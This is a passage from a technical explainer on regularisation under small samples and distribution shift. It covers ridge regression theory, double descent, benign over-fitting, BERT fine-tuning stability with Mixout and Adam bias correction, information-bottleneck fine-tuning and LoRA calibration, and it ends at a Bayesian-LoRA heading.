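At the recommended sample sizes, penalties are safer but less necessary. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, found that calibration slopes were on average close to 1 for all methods, including maximum likelihood. Penalties reduced over-fitting slightly further but made the slopes vary more between samples. Šinkovec and colleagues fitted their methods to 275 real patients, two more than the recommended minimum for that problem, and the slopes on 1,539 other patients were all between 0.87 and 1.16.

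Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, propose simulating the whole study in advance. The researcher specifies a plausible true model, generates many samples of a given size, fits the intended method to each, and examines the full spread of results. Their example is a model for the risk of complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder with high blood pressure. The model has ten coefficients and a true AUROC of 0.76, and the formula gives a recommended sample size of 456 patients. They compared samples of this size with samples of 75. The table gives the mean slope with its 95% range, the mean distance between predicted and true risk in percentage points, and the mean AUROC.

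| Method | Slope, n = 75 | Error | AUROC | Slope, n = 456 | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.45 (0.17 to 0.83) | 15 | 0.68 | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) | 5.1 | 0.75 |
| Ridge, cross-validation | 1.80 (0.34 to 7.15) | 11 | 0.70 | 1.10 (0.82 to 1.50) | 4.8 | 0.74 |
| Ridge, Bayesian | 1.27 (0.35 to 4.02) | 11 | 0.70 | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.35) | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| Lasso, cross-validation | 0.95 (0 to 3.18) | 13 | 0.65 | 0.99 (0.76 to 1.33) | 5.1 | 0.74 |

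In the lasso row, the mean slope with 75 patients is nearly perfect, but this average is misleading because a given study could easily produce predictions that are far too extreme or far too moderate.

With 75 patients, the ridge row shows an expected calibration slope of 1.80, which is badly calibrated, yet ridge's predicted risks were closer to the truth than those of maximum likelihood and its AUROC was higher. Both can be true because ridge's predictions were too close to the average risk, which limits the error for any one patient, while an over-fitted model can give a risk of 95% to a patient whose true risk is 40%. The simulations that counted most strongly against ridge used the calibration slope as their measure. Measured by the error in predicted risk, a penalty often helps even in a very small sample, although an error of 11 percentage points is still large for a decision about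 treatment.

By either standard, adding patients helped far more than improving the penalty. Going from 75 to 456 patients cut the error by more than half for every method in the table, while the choice of method changed it by at most 4 points. Even 456 patients may be too few to give dependable risks and not just a good average. At that size, Bayesian ridge had a 70% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Riley and colleagues found that the study would need about 1,000 patients to raise that chance to 90%.

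## Ridge regression when the test distribution moves

In the patient studies, the main difficulty was estimating the penalty strength, λ. Under a shift, even the ideal λ for the source may be a poor choice for the target. Ridge regression, which predicts a number by least squares with an L2 penalty, is simple enough to show this by direct calculation. The calculation gives the λ that someone who knew the true weights would choose, so errors in estimating λ don't affect the result.

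### The best penalty for each input

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and the inputs in a sample of n examples are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Least squares then estimates each weight separately. The estimate for input j is its true weight b_j plus a random error with mean zero and variance v = σ²/n. Adding the penalty λ Σⱼ wⱼ² to the mean squared error divides every estimate by 1 + λ. The expected squared error of the weight, split into squared bias and variance, is

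error_j = (λ/(1 + λ))² b_j² + v/(1 + λ)² = (λ² b_j² + v)/(1 + λ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best penalty for that input:

λ = v / b_j².

Ridge regression applies the same λ to all inputs, so the choice of λ is a compromise between weak inputs, which need a strong penalty, and strong inputs, which need hardly any.

The test data determine how much each input counts in that compromise. If the inputs stay uncorrelated in the target but input j has variance t_j, the prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise is Σⱼ t_j · error_j. The best single penalty is then

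λ = v Σⱼ t_j / Σⱼ t_j b_j².

In this example, two inputs have true weights 2 and 0.5, and v is 0.1. Both inputs have equal variance in the source, so the best λ there is 0.2/4.25, or about 0.047. The table gives the prediction error for this λ, for no penalty, and for λ = 0.4, the best value for the input with weight 0.5 alone.

| Inputs that vary in the test data | No penalty | λ = 0.047 | λ = 0.4 |
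|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the source | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.449 |
| Only the weak one | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.071 |
| Only the strong one | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.378 |

Setting λ = 0.4 cuts the error from 0.100 to 0.071 if the target varies only along the weak input, but raises it from 0.100 to 0.378 if the target varies only along the strong input. Even the best penalty for the strong input, λ = 0.025, would lower the error only to 0.098, so a penalty can raise the error there far more than it can lower it. The penalty tuned on the source does not raise the error in either target, but it achieves less than a third of the possible improvement when only the weak input varies.

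### When covariate shift leaves the best penalty unchanged

Real inputs are correlated and differ in variance. The calculation still works after a rotation to the principal directions of the sample, which are uncorrelated combinations of the inputs. If direction j has variance s_j in the sample, the error of its weight becomes

error_j = (λ² b_j² + s_j v)/(s_j + λ)².

The best λ for a single direction is still v/b_j², whatever its variance. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) derive the best λ for all directions together when there is no shift. This λ equals v divided by a weighted average of the squared true weights. Because the averaging weights depend on the variances and on λ itself, Timmermans and Alvarez find λ by iteration.

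A covariate shift changes only the averaging weights. If all the b_j² are equal, every average of them is the same, so the best λ does not depend on the target. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove this for true weights drawn at random with equal variance in every direction. The best λ is then (p/n)/SNR for any covariate shift, where p is the number of inputs and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the sum of the squared true weights divided by σ². Cross-validation on the source would therefore estimate the best λ for every target.

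This is reassuring only as far as the assumption holds, and Patil and colleagues call the assumption generally unrealistic. In most problems a few inputs matter much more than the rest. A developer who expects the target to vary mainly along inputs that matter little has a reason to use a stronger penalty than the source suggests.

### When the true weights change

Now take a concept shift, in which a single input has a true weight of 1 in the source and 1.5 in the target. Again let v be 0.1. The estimate is still centred on 1/(1 + λ), but it should be 1.5, so the error is

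(1.5 − 1/(1 + λ))² + v/(1 + λ)².

The target error is lowest when 1 + λ = 1.1/1.5, which gives λ ≈ −0.27. The best penalty is negative, so training should reward large weights. With λ = 0.1, the best value for the source, the target error is 0.43. It falls to 0.35 with no penalty and to 0.20 with the negative penalty.

The weights stay finite under a negative penalty as long as λ is above minus the smallest variance s_j in the sample. In this example, λ must be above −1. The squared error grows with the square of the weights, and above this limit it rises faster than the penalty falls.

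For a general source weight b and target weight b₀ of the same sign, the best penalty is

λ = (b² + v)/(b·b₀) − 1.

With b = 1 and v = 0.1, the best λ is negative if the target weight is above 1.1. If the target weight is 0.5, the best λ is 1.2, twelve times the best value for the source. If the weight changes sign between source and target, the best λ is infinite, because ignoring the input gives better predictions than using a weight with the wrong sign.

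### General conditions for a negative penalty

Patil and colleagues derive the sign of the best ridge penalty when the number of examples, n, and the number of inputs, p, are both large and in a fixed ratio. Their results depend mainly on whether n is greater than p.

| Change from source to target | More examples than inputs | More inputs than examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never negative | Negative if the large true weights lie along high-variance directions and noise is low |
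| Covariate shift | Never negative | Negative if the target varies more along the large true weights and noise is low |
| Change in true weights | Negative if the weights grow in suitable directions and noise is low | Negative if, in addition, the condition for no change holds |

With more examples than inputs, least squares without a penalty gives the true weights on average. A negative λ would add bias and increase the variance, so it can only increase the error under covariate shift. With more inputs than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the sample perfectly, and ridge with λ close to zero gives the set with the smallest sum of squares. This already shrinks the weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and there are 1.5 times as many inputs as examples, each fitted weight is on average only two-thirds of its true value. A negative penalty can undo part of this shrinkage, but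 it increases the variance.

The covariate-shift condition becomes concrete when the source inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance and the average variance stays at 1 in the target. By their risk formula, the best penalty is negative if the shift raises the variance that the true weights explain by more than

(p/(p − n))³ σ².

In one of the paper's examples, p is 1.5n and the noise variance σ² is 0.01, so the threshold is 27 × 0.01 = 0.27. The shift raises the explained variance from 0.50 to 0.83, an increase of 0.33, which exceeds the threshold. If σ² were 0.02, the threshold would be 0.54 and the same increase would be too small, so the effect requires data with little noise.

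They also tested real images, using 64 handwritten digits for training and 1,000 random features of each image. The model predicted each digit's value as a number. They then increased the shift by removing one digit class at a time from the test set. With all digits present, the best λ was 1.03. It fell to 0.48 without the fours, to 0.00 without threes and fours, and to −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. When they removed the ones as well, it rose to 1.44. They suggest that this last step weakened the alignment between the test data and the true weights, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and five values with one reversal are weak evidence for a trend.

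The theory describes the best penalty but doesn't give a way to find it from data. Most software searches only positive values of λ, so a developer who has labelled target data and many more input variables than examples might miss the best λ if it is negative.

### Double descent

Without a penalty, more training data can make a model worse. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 500 uncorrelated inputs, noise variance 0.25 and true weights whose squares sum to 1. The table applies the theory of ridge regression to this example and shows the expected error beyond the noise. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1 by this measure.

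| Training examples | 100 | 250 | 400 | 490 | 600 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 13.6 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Best penalty | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the error falls, climbs steeply as the number of examples approaches the number of inputs, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The same peak appears when the sample is fixed and the model grows, at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit the training data exactly.

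The formula for a single direction explains the peak. Without a penalty, the error of the weight in direction j is v/s_j. When n is close to p, the sample hardly varies along some directions, so s_j is tiny there and a little noise can produce a very large weight. If v is 0.1 and s_j is 0.01, the error is 10. A penalty with λ = 0.4 reduces it to 0.24 if the true weight is 0.5. When there are far more inputs than examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the smallest of them avoids such extreme values.

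Nakkiran and colleagues prove that for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of equal variance, ridge with the best λ never gets worse with more data. The same holds for any larger λ if the penalty is added to the sum of squared errors, as is usual, rather than to their mean. They also construct an exception with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that depends on the input. Patil and colleagues extend the guarantee to any covariate shift or change in the true weights, in the limit of large n and p and under conditions on the inputs, but only for the λ that is best for the target distribution.

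### Tuning on the source or on the target

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) compares the λ that is best for the source with the other choice. The model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training is ridge regression on the hidden units' outputs. In the source, a fifth of the input directions had variance 4 and the rest had variance 0.25. A hard shift moved variance from the high-variance directions to the low-variance ones.

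The error never rose as the network got wider when λ was tuned on the target. With λ tuned on the source, a bump in the error remained under hard shifts, though no longer at the interpolation threshold. Both values of λ were computed from the exact theory, so noisy cross-validation did not cause the bump.

The difference was largest for narrow networks, where a hard shift required a much stronger penalty than the source distribution did. The two penalties were similar for networks with more hidden units than training examples, and they are identical in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, these networks behave like ordinary ridge regression, and Tripuraneni and colleagues drew the true weights with equal variance in all directions, so the result matches the earlier one for equal weights. The penalties may differ when a few directions matter most. At infinite width, the best penalty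 is negative when label noise is low, even without a shift, because the nonlinear hidden units already regularise the model.

Developers with data from several sources must also choose whether to pool the data or fit one model per source and average the predictions. In *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) study sources that share true weights but differ in their average inputs. When the true weights were random with equal variance and each method used its best λ, pooling always had the lower error.

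The exception is a case of double descent. Suppose two hospitals each have 250 patients, with the same 500 measurements per patient as in the earlier example. Without a penalty, each hospital's model has an error of about 0.75, while the pooled sample has as many patients as measurements, which is where the error peaks. Averaging the two separate models avoids this peak, but so does adding a penalty to the pooled model.

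### When fitting the noise stays harmless

Benign interpolation can occur even when the training data are noisy, which is called benign over-fitting. In linear models this happens when the inputs have a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and a very large number of low-variance directions. The model learns the signal along the high-variance directions and spreads the noise thinly over the others. New examples hardly vary along the low-variance directions, so the memorised noise has little effect on the model's predictions for them. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) adds that such a model can be unstable, because replacing one training example may change it noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error.

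That average is over the source distribution, so a shift can remove the protection. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, bound the damage. For k major directions, the part of the error that comes from noise is at most a constant times

σ² (a·k/n + m·n/R).

Here R is roughly the number of minor directions, a measures how much the target increases the variance along the major directions, and m does the same for the minor ones. Without a shift, a and m are both 1. With k = 5, n = 100 and R = 10,000, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If the target has 100 times the source's variance along every minor direction, the bracket becomes 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, and the memorised noise dominates. As long as the target's total variance along the minor directions stays small, how it is distributed among them matters little.

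When the target does vary strongly along the minor directions, tuning λ cannot fully repair ridge. In an example that Tang and colleagues use, the major directions have variance 1, and about √n minor directions have variance of about 1/√n and true weights of zero. The target has variance 1 in all directions. For small penalties above 1/√n, the two main parts of the error are roughly

σ²/(nλ²) from noise along the minor directions, and λ² Σⱼ b_j² from shrinking the major weights.

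Raising λ reduces the first part and increases the second. Their product does not depend on λ, so their sum cannot fall below a constant multiple of 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data.

The cause is that, under the rule λ = v/b_j², the minor directions need an infinite penalty because their true weights are zero, while the major ones need almost none. Principal component regression comes close to this by fitting an unpenalised regression on the k directions with the most variance and giving all others a weight of zero. In the same example its error falls as 1/n, so halving the error takes only twice the data. The method depends on a clear gap in variance between major and minor directions, and on the signal lying along the major ones. If a low-variance direction carries signal that matters in the target, the method discards it.

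### From regression to classification

Some of these results disappear when the model only has to choose between two classes. In the first example, with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, ridge divides all weights by the same number. A classifier that predicts "ill" when the weighted sum is positive makes the same decisions for every λ above −1, so λ = 0.4 would not reduce its accuracy and λ = −0.27 would not improve it. If the inputs differ in variance, ridge multiplies the weight in direction j by s_j/(s_j + λ). This shrinks the weights in low-variance directions more than the others, which can change decisions.

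The overall size of the weights does matter for predicted probabilities. If every true coefficient of a logistic regression is 1.5 times as large in the target as in the source, a model with the right source coefficients has a calibration slope of 1.5 in the target. Multiplying its coefficients by 1.5 after training would correct this, but finding that factor requires labelled target data. A negative L2 penalty during training does not work for logistic regression, because the log loss grows at most linearly with the weights while the reward for large weights grows with their square, so the objective has no minimum.

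Double descent also occurs in linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds with a line or plane. *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (2022) shows that the classifier's error peaks when the number of inputs is close to the number of examples. A penalty of 0.0001 lowered the peak and a penalty of 1 removed it. Nakkiran and colleagues found in experiments that a well-tuned L2 penalty also prevented double descent in classifiers built on random features and in convolutional networks, though they have no proof for these models.

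Benign over-fitting can also occur in linear classifiers. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) shows that adding an intercept, which most practical classifiers have, puts extra constraints on the variances of the inputs. These constraints are strongest when some training labels are wrong, and the data then sometimes need more dimensions for the over-fitting to be harmless.

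The theory also produces a straight line like the one Miller and colleagues found for classifiers. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, for unpenalised random-feature models with more hidden units than examples, the error on the target is a linear function of the error on the source as the width varies, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts. Their plot of this line looks like their plot of image classifiers' accuracies on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on altered versions of it. The resemblance is only qualitative, since the theorem concerns squared error, not accuracy. The line also bends sharply for models with fewer hidden units than examples.

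## Fine-tuning language models on small datasets

Ridge regression pulls weights towards zero, a natural choice when nobody knows anything about them beforehand. A pretrained network already has useful weights, so a penalty can pull towards those instead. Researchers tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned general features of English by predicting hidden words in a large amount of text, and its larger version has 340 million weights. To turn it into a classifier, developers replace its output layer and continue training the whole network on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

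With a few thousand examples or fewer, fine-tuning the larger version often failed. Developers repeated the same training with different random seeds, which set the initial weights of the new layer and the order of the examples. Some runs gave a good classifier, while others did no better than always predicting the most common label. Most studies of the problem use four tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests:

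- RTE: decide whether one sentence follows from another (about 2,500 training pairs).
- MRPC: decide whether two sentences mean the same (about 3,700 pairs).
- CoLA: decide whether a sentence is grammatical (about 8,600 sentences). The score is a correlation, which is 0 for a constant answer and 100 for a perfect one.
- STS-B: rate the similarity of two sentences (about 5,800 pairs).

### Mixout

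*Mixout* (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019) is a regulariser that keeps the network close to its pretrained weights. At each training step, it picks units at random, each with probability p, and temporarily resets their outgoing weights to the pretrained values. It multiplies the other weights' distance from their pretrained values by 1/(1 − p), so that the average stays the same. Suppose a weight was 0.5 after pretraining and is now 0.6, and p is 0.7. In 70% of steps the network uses 0.5, and in the other 30% it uses 0.5 + 0.1/0.3 = 0.83, so the average is 0.6. Dropout does the same with zero in place of the pretrained value.

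The random resetting acts as a penalty because large departures from the pretrained weights make the network's output vary more from step to step. If the loss L is quadratic with curvature m, its average over the random resets is

L(w) + (m/2) · (p/(1 − p)) · ‖w − w_pre‖².

This is an L2 penalty centred on the pretrained weights w_pre, which in Bayesian terms is a Gaussian prior with mean w_pre. The factor p/(1 − p) is 2.3 for p = 0.7 and 9 for p = 0.9. Freezing the pretrained network corresponds to the limit of an infinitely strong penalty. The formula is only a guide because the loss of a real network is not quadratic.

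Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT 20 times per task, for three epochs each time. The table shows the mean score on held-out data, with the best run's score in brackets.

| Task | Dropout, weight decay towards zero | Weight decay towards pretrained weights (λ = 0.01) | Mixout, p = 0.7 | Mixout, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 56.5 (73.6) | 56.3 (71.5) | 61.6 (74.0) | 64.0 (74.0) |
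| MRPC | 83.4 (90.4) | 86.2 (91.6) | 87.1 (91.1) | 89.0 (90.7) |
| CoLA | 38.8 (63.3) | 41.9 (65.6) | 57.4 (62.1) | 57.9 (63.8) |
| STS-B | 82.4 (90.3) | 85.4 (90.5) | 89.6 (90.3) | 89.4 (90.3) |

Mixout raised the mean scores a great deal but hardly changed the best runs. On CoLA, seven of the 20 runs failed with the standard recipe and one failed with Mixout at p = 0.7. If a failed run scores 0, the 13 successful standard runs averaged 59.7 and the 19 successful Mixout runs averaged 60.4. Nearly all of the improvement on CoLA therefore came from preventing failures rather than from better generalisation in the successful runs. On SST-2, a larger dataset where fine-tuning is stable, the mean was 93.4 with the standard recipe and 93.5 with Mixout plus weight decay towards the pretrained weights.

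### Why the runs failed

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow found in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (2020) that the training loss of failed runs on RTE stayed close to ln 2 = 0.69, the loss from giving both labels a probability of 50%. Because training error was high too, these runs were not over-fitting. The gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, so most of the network had stopped learning.

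One cause was a small change that BERT's developers had made to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a moving average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

step = learning rate × m/√v

Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v) both start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam normally corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t. The version for BERT left out this bias correction, and several popular libraries copied that version. Without the correction, m is 0.1g and √v is 0.032g at the first step, where g is the gradient, so the step is 3.2 times too large. By step 10 the factor is 6.5. Three epochs on RTE in batches of 32 take about 234 steps, and the factor is still 2.2 at the last step. On a large dataset, most of the training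 happens after the factor has fallen close to 1. The usual recipe also raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of the steps, which offsets some of the excess, but evidently not enough.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned BERT with 50 seeds per task, with and without Adam's bias correction. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. With it, scores varied much less between seeds on all four tasks.

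The other cause of failed runs was too few training steps. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed when they trained for three epochs, but only one failed across all three tasks when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset. Small datasets had caused failures mainly because developers fixed the number of epochs, so fewer examples meant fewer steps. Accuracy was still lower with 1,000 examples than with the full data, and training for more steps did not close that gap.

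Longer training did not cause harmful over-fitting either. Among 450 models that Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on RTE, held-out accuracy did not fall even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001. Image networks can similarly fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. Their recipe is therefore simply to use bias correction and train for 20 epochs. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across seeds for this recipe, the original recipe, and Mixout combined with weight decay.

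| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 51.9 ± 20.9 |
| Bias correction, 20 epochs | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Lee and colleagues' highest mean scores for any version of Mixout were 66.5, 89.0 and 58.7, which are also below the scores in the last row. On RTE the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds, and the best single run scored 74.4 with Mixout and 71.1 with the longer training.

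### Regularisers with a corrected optimiser

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Mixout adds anything to a corrected optimiser, using 20 seeds per task. In an earlier study with uncorrected Adam, Mixout had raised the mean on MRPC from 83.4 to as much as 89.0, and on STS-B from 82.4 to 89.6. With corrected Adam, the mean on MRPC was 90.8 without Mixout and 90.4 with it, and on STS-B it was 89.0 without and 89.2 with. The two studies scored different examples, so only the changes are comparable, but on these two tasks the benefit had almost disappeared. Weight decay towards the pretrained weights made no noticeable difference on any of the four tasks.

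Zhang and colleagues did the opposite of Mixout for part of the network. They discarded the pretrained weights of the top layers, between one and six of BERT's 24, and started those layers from random values. This raised the mean on RTE from 69.5 to 72.6. Training for longer with all the pretrained weights gave 72.3, and combining longer training with the random restart gave 73.1. The top layers seem to be so specialised in predicting hidden words that they are a poor starting point for other tasks. A prior centred on the pretrained weights is thus an assumption about the task, as is a preference for small weights, and it may hold for some layers and fail for others.

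More data helped RTE most. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs for the same kind of task, before fine-tuning it on RTE, and mean accuracy rose to 81.8%.

Some later regularisers have not yet been compared fairly with plain fine-tuning. In *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2021) add random noise near the bottom of the network and penalise the change it causes in the output of each later layer. Across 25 seeds, the mean on RTE was 73.3, compared with 70.1 for plain fine-tuning and 71.4 for Mixout. The gain over plain fine-tuning cannot come from preventing failed runs, because even one failure would have pushed the standard deviation of the plain runs above the reported 1.8. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the training examples from 95.9% to 90.7%, as expected if it reduces over-fitting.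 However, Hua and colleagues used Adam without bias correction and trained for only three epochs. A fourth epoch raised the mean for plain fine-tuning to 70.7, but they did not try the 20 epochs that Mosbach and colleagues recommend.

### The variational information bottleneck

The variational information bottleneck limits how much information about the input reaches the classifier, whereas mixout limits how far the weights can move. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) applies the bottleneck to BERT, which turns each text into a vector of several hundred numbers. These numbers encode topic, style, grammar and much else, and when there are few training examples, some of them will match the labels by chance.

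Their method inserts a small network, the encoder, between BERT and the output layer. For each input x, the encoder computes a mean and a variance for each of K coordinates, where K is between 12 and 384. It then draws a random vector z from the Gaussian distribution p(z | x) with these means and variances. The output layer has to predict the label from z alone. Training minimises the average over the examples of

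E[−log q(y | z)] + β · KL[p(z | x) ‖ r(z)].

The first term is the usual log loss of the output layer q, averaged over the random draws of z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of z for this input is from a reference distribution r(z) shared by all inputs. The coefficient β sets the weight of this divergence.

If r is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, a coordinate with mean μ and variance σ² costs

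½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

For μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the KL divergence is ½ (1 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.69) = 0.60 nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural. A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input has zero divergence, but it is pure noise and carries no information about x. To transmit information, the encoder has to move the mean away from 0 for some inputs or reduce the noise, and both increase the divergence. Reducing the variance to 0.000001 while keeping μ = 1 raises it to 6.9 nats.

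Averaged over inputs, the KL term equals the mutual information between x and z, which is the amount of information z contains about x, plus the divergence between the overall distribution of z and r. This divergence is never negative, so the KL term is an upper bound on the mutual information. Training removes a feature if β times the amount it adds to the KL term exceeds the reduction in log loss it brings. This removes irrelevant features, such as the topic of a text when the task is to judge its grammar, and redundant features, which would predict the label on their own but add no predictive information to the features already in z.

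### Results on seven small datasets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used corrected Adam and trained for 6 to 25 epochs with early stopping, so their baseline lacks the faults that made Mixout look so effective. The first table shows accuracy on three GLUE tasks (correlation for STS-B), averaged over three runs of the smaller, 110-million-weight BERT. The row with β = 0 keeps the encoder but removes the KL term.

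| Method | MRPC | STS-B | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.8 | 84.9 | 67.9 |
| Stronger dropout | 87.3 | 84.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixout | 87.0 | 85.2 | 67.7 |
| Weight decay towards pretrained weights | 87.6 | 85.0 | 68.6 |
| Encoder only (β = 0) | 88.6 | 87.1 | 69.6 |
| Information bottleneck | 89.2 | 87.6 | 70.5 |

The training sets for the other four datasets are samples of different sizes from larger collections. SNLI and MNLI consist of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. IMDB and Yelp consist of reviews to classify by sentiment. Each cell gives the accuracy of plain fine-tuning, followed by that of the bottleneck.

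| Dataset | 200 examples | 1,000 examples | 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 58.7 → 61.4 | 74.7 → 75.8 | 80.9 → 81.3 |
| MNLI | 49.9 → 53.6 | 65.2 → 66.4 | 73.1 → 74.2 |
| IMDB | 79.0 → 83.1 | 84.8 → 85.0 | 87.0 → 87.2 |
| Yelp | 41.6 → 42.3 | 46.8 → 48.0 | 51.9 → 51.3 |

The gains from the bottleneck mostly shrink as the data grow, as one would expect if it reduces over-fitting. With 6,000 examples, dropout did better than the bottleneck on three of the four datasets.

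Unlike Mixout's gain, the bottleneck's gain remains when the baseline is corrected, but the KL term accounts for less than half of it. The encoder alone achieved 54% of the gain on MRPC, 80% on STS-B and 65% on RTE. The KL term added the remaining 0.5 to 0.9 points, and with three runs per method, a difference of that size on RTE could be due to chance. The small values of β help to explain the KL term's limited effect. The largest β in the GLUE experiments grew from 0.0001 in the first epoch to 0.0006 in the sixth. At 0.0006, keeping a coordinate that adds 0.60 nats to the KL term reduces the total loss if it lowers the log loss by just 0.0004. Much of the benefit may come from compressing BERT's vector into fewer numbers, which requires no probabilistic objective.

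### Shortcuts and other inference datasets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected the bottleneck to help with distribution shift as well, because of how people wrote the sentence pairs in SNLI and MNLI. Annotators who had to write a contradiction often used a negation, for example, so a classifier can often predict the label from the second sentence alone. Such shortcuts rarely work in other datasets. They argue that a classifier needs many superficial cues to predict as well as it could from a few features of the meaning, so the KL term should favour the meaning, which takes less information to encode. This depends on the data, because the same objective will favour a superficial cue if that cue predicts the source labels well and takes little information to encode.

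Models trained on 6,000 sentence pairs from SNLI or MNLI were tested on 15 sets of sentence pairs. The bottleneck improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 sets with either training source. Its average gain over all 15 was 5.5 points for models trained on SNLI and 3.8 points for those trained on MNLI. Weight decay gained about 1 point in both cases. The table shows eight of the sets, including the two on which the bottleneck gave no gain.

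| Test set | From SNLI: plain | Bottleneck | From MNLI: plain | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 48.5 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 69.2 |
| ADD1 | 78.8 | 84.8 | 66.2 | 83.0 |
| SPR | 50.2 | 65.7 | 59.2 | 65.6 |
| SciTail | 62.3 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 75.7 |
| DPR | 50.8 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | 58.3 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| SNLI | 80.5 | 81.8 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| MNLI | 61.8 | 66.8 | 72.7 | 74.7 |

The 15 tests include the source's own test set and a subset of its harder examples, so not all of them are out-of-distribution. Still, the gains on the other tests are larger than the improvement on the source would lead us to expect. If accuracy on MNLI followed accuracy on SNLI along a line with slope 1 on the probit scale, the rise from 80.5% to 81.8% on SNLI would correspond to a rise from 61.8% to about 63.6% on MNLI. The model reached 66.8% on MNLI, so its effective robustness is about 3 points.

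Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also found direct evidence that the bottleneck made shortcuts harder to use. They froze the trained networks and trained a new classifier to predict the label from the second sentence alone. Its accuracy on held-out SNLI pairs was 53.7% with plain BERT and 36.7% with the bottleneck. Guessing gives about 33%.

The experiment's weakness is model selection. The researchers chose K and β separately for each test set, using labelled development data from that target. A developer with no labelled target data could not do this. The bottleneck also had many more settings to choose from than plain fine-tuning. The results show that some setting of the bottleneck transfers better to each target, but not that a developer could find that setting using only source data. Bottleneck penalties have also been tried on images from several domains, where the same difficulty arises.

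### Low-rank adaptation

Later language models have billions of weights, and developers often fine-tune them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, the layer uses

W + (α/r) B A,

where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning would change 16.8 million weights. With r = 9, LoRA trains 9 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 73,728, or 0.4% as many. The correction can depend on only nine combinations of the layer's inputs, so LoRA is a regulariser even though it adds no penalty to the loss.

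Fine-tuning with LoRA does not prevent over-confidence on small datasets. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from 2023, on six sets of questions with fixed answer choices. The smallest, WinoGrande-S, has 640 training questions, while LoRA had 4.48 million weights to train. The model fine-tuned with plain LoRA answered 68% of the test questions correctly, but its log loss was 2.75. Each question has two possible answers, and always giving both a probability of 50% would produce a log loss of only 0.69. The model's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, was 30.8 points. If nearly all of that gap was over-confidence, the model was on average about 99% sure of its answers.

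### Bayesian-LoRA

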